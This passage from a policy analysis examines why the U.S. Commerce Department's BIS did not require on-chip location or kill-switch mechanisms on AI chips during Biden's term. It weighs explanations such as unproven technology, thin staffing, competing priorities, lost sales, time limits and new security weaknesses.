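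Leading advocates of on-chip mechanisms wrote that they did not strongly favor any particular technical design, and that some of the mechanisms they liked might turn out to be ineffective or counterproductive. So even they did not ask for an immediate mandate covering all of the mechanisms. They and Estevez agreed that the more powerful functions needed proof, and they wanted the government to help produce it.

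The diffusion rule came out about five weeks after the working paper. That left very little time for the paper to change a rule of that size, so the location condition probably originated earlier.

### Whether BIS could have judged a design

At an event six days before Biden left office, Estevez said his agency's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office dealing with risky foreign technology in the United States. Staffing was also flat, he said, while license applications had at least doubled. The agency's computer system was so old that officials had to search by hand for past decisions about a company on the Entity List (CSIS transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*).

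Official trade figures support his point about workload. According to *The Decisive Decade*, a December 2024 strategy document from the U.S. Department of Commerce, exports under BIS licenses had grown 176 percent since 2010, three times as fast as exports overall. If staffing really was flat, each employee was responsible for about 2.8 times as much licensed trade as in 2010.

BIS also had few people who knew how to make chips. Estevez said that when he took the job, "frankly no one on my team had ever made a semiconductor", though he added that someone probably had. He learned what makes a good AI chip by talking to NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and AI developers, and he acknowledged that BIS had set the wrong threshold in its 2022 controls. CSIS attributes some gaps in those controls to "technocratic blind spots".

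GAO found that BIS consulted experts at the Department of Energy and an advisory committee of industry and government representatives when it drafted the chip rules. That can work for a performance threshold, because a chip's manufacturer usually knows its speed and any laboratory can measure it. To judge a security mechanism, BIS would have needed engineers who could try to break it. The chipmakers, who understood the hardware best, had a financial interest in its conclusion.

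BIS may have regarded the technology as unproven partly because its own staff could not test it. No official said so publicly, but it follows from Estevez's account of the staff and the standard he set in March 2024.

The backlog of comments also supports this explanation. According to GAO, BIS was still reviewing some of the comments on its October 2023 rules as of October 2024, nine months after the comment deadline. These may have included the answers to question 2.

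However, lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation. BIS had expected about 3,000 notifications a year for chips just below the new thresholds, but had received only 66 in total by GAO's December 2024 review. Once Congress funded the office for foreign technology, it grew from four or five borrowed employees to more than 80 in about two years, so BIS could build expertise when it had the money.

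The shortage of technical skill continued after the administration left office. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional hearing that Commerce needed a "greater level of technical staff" to design and monitor export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025).

### Controls that officials considered more urgent

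Officials had to divide their attention between on-chip mechanisms and problems that those mechanisms could not solve. If China learned to make its own advanced AI chips, a location check in NVIDIA's products would not apply to them. BIS therefore put much of its effort into restricting China's access to the machines and materials it needed to make those chips.

The export controls had one large gap in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor very quickly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules restricted this memory for China as a whole, so Chinese firms could still buy huge volumes. BIS closed the gap in December 2024. According to Estevez, that month's measures also put about 120 Chinese makers of chip tools on the Entity List and denied them parts for machines they were trying to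 copy.

Officials described this work as urgent. In November 2023, Kendler said BIS "could not wait" for allies to adopt similar controls before releasing that October's rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023). Estevez recalled spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with the commerce secretary and the national security adviser discussing a parameter in an export rule.

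None of them said that BIS had put on-chip mechanisms aside to make time for memory and chipmaking tools, but the same small group of senior officials dealt with both. Memory and chipmaking tools also suited BIS's usual methods, since it could write a technical description and require a license without waiting for anyone to invent a product.

Two strategy documents from late 2024 suggest that on-chip mechanisms were a low priority. On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He ordered intelligence agencies to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and told officials who review foreign investments to consider whether a deal would reveal advances in hardware. He also gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.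 The memorandum's public text does not mention on-chip mechanisms.

That omission is only weak evidence, because the memorandum has a classified annex that covers countering adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects. If officials had discussed a secret method of tracking or limiting chips, they would have had an obvious reason to put it in the annex.

*The Decisive Decade* covers export controls in its chapters on critical technologies and global security. It describes faster rulemaking, wider use of the foreign direct product rule and stronger enforcement, but no on-chip mechanisms. This omission is more significant because the U.S. Department of Commerce was listing the tools it used to keep advanced technology from adversaries, and BIS had asked for a hardware solution only 14 months earlier.

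BIS could also get some of the same assurance without changes to chips, through the program for approved data centers that it had created by September 2024.

### Lost sales and foreign distrust

The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned BIS that on-chip mechanisms would drive away foreign buyers. Its members could lose substantial sales, since China alone accounted for 35 percent of US chip sales in 2022. It is less clear whether the warning influenced BIS.

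Raimondo was willing to cost chip companies money. In December 2023, she told an audience that included chip executives, "Protecting our national security matters more than short-term revenue", according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia needs to stop redesigning chips for China*. BIS had just stopped NVIDIA from selling China two chips designed for that market. Since BIS accepted those losses, it probably would not have rejected a cheap location check only because the check might reduce sales.

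Estevez did treat long-term competitiveness as a security concern. He said in January 2025 that if a rule hurt a company so much that the United States lost its capacity to innovate, "that's a national security risk, too". *The Decisive Decade* commits the department to avoid unduly harming American industry, and warns that some controls cost American firms money without any appreciable security benefit when adversaries can buy elsewhere. An on-chip mechanism could have done such harm if it sent German or Japanese customers to non-American suppliers.

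Companies told GAO that foreign firms were already replacing American parts because of the export rules. Like CNAS before them, they blamed the controls in general, so their complaint does not show how buyers would respond to a security feature that let them avoid a license.

Public discussion of trust grew after 2024. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asked whether the measures in the Chip Security Act would "preserve global trust" in American technology. NVIDIA adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes in its defense of the act. These statements show why a later administration might hesitate, but they can't establish what BIS officials thought in early 2024.

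### The risk of adding a weakness

A mechanism that lets an outsider disable a chip could also let an attacker disable it. No Biden administration official is known to have given this risk as a reason for not requiring such a mechanism, but officials worried about the same risk in other products.

On the day Estevez spoke at CSIS, BIS completed a ban on certain cars and car parts linked to China or Russia. Estevez explained that a software update from abroad could stop a car from starting: "The car becomes brick." He did not make the comparison himself, but a Saudi or German data center operator could make the same complaint about an American chip that stops working when Washington does not renew its license.

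The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch, which could endanger lives if the chips ran hospital equipment or critical infrastructure. This overstates the act as introduced, because its immediate requirement was to verify a chip's location. The objection applies better to operating licenses, which depend on stopping or slowing a chip.

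The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check in software would not create a back door, and that it would reveal a chip's position only to within about 50 miles. This is reasonable if the check only has the chip sign a number and send it back. Any new code can contain mistakes, but an attacker could do much less with a small program that cannot shut down the chip. So the risk of sabotage is a strong argument against the most powerful mechanisms, but only a modest one against the simplest.

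### The end of Biden's term

Biden had 15 months left in office when BIS released question 2, less than even the shortest CNAS estimate for developing secure hardware.

Writing a rule was quicker than developing on-chip hardware. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the October 2022 controls in spring 2022, so they produced a much larger rule than an on-chip mandate in roughly half a year. In 2024, BIS could have announced a future requirement and given companies several years to comply. It could also have required a firmware mechanism sooner, since Petrie expected one to take only months to develop.

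BIS issued rules faster as the term ended. Estevez said that it was issuing "a rule or two a day" that week. He wanted to finish national security rules already in preparation because a new team could lose months learning the process. The diffusion rule, which included a location condition, was one of them. Lack of time may have kept a broader requirement out of that rule, but no official has said that BIS was preparing one.

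### The evidence compared

The explanations overlap, and officials may have had several reasons at once. In order of the evidence behind them, they are:

| Explanation | What officials said publicly | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven technology | Estevez gave it as the reason | Location checks could run on existing chips |
| Limited staff and skill | Estevez described the shortage, but did not link it to on-chip mechanisms | BIS could hire quickly with funding and consult experts elsewhere |
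| More urgent controls | Officials stressed their urgency, but did not say they displaced anything | BIS found time for other new programs |
| Lost sales and distrust | Officials promised to protect competitiveness in general | Raimondo accepted large losses of revenue |
| Too little time | Estevez said that transitions cost months | BIS issued more rules as the term ended |
| New weaknesses in chips | Nothing about American AI chips | A location check need not be able to stop a chip |

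Only the first explanation is supported by a direct statement. The second ranks above the third because it also helps explain why the technology remained unproven. The order of the last three is less certain, since an official could have found any of them persuasive without saying so publicly.

In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill for the following year and, in the accompanying report, directed Commerce to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control, as CNAS notes. Commerce is not known to have published a reply. If it wrote one, the reply should contain the department's own technical judgment from after Estevez's news conference, which might resolve much of the uncertainty about why officials did not mandate these mechanisms.

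BIS's internal analysis of the answers to question 2 would show whether its staff thought any design was workable, and whether a chipmaker had privately offered one. Six other departments reviewed drafts of the October 2023 rules. Similar review comments on the diffusion rule could show who proposed the location condition and whether anyone wanted to apply it more widely. An objection from the Energy Department about physical attacks would support the technical explanation, while one from the State Department about allies would support the explanation based on trust.

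The minutes of BIS's industry advisory committee could show whether chipmakers privately repeated their warning about sales. The classified annex to Biden's memorandum could show whether the White House had considered on-chip mechanisms.
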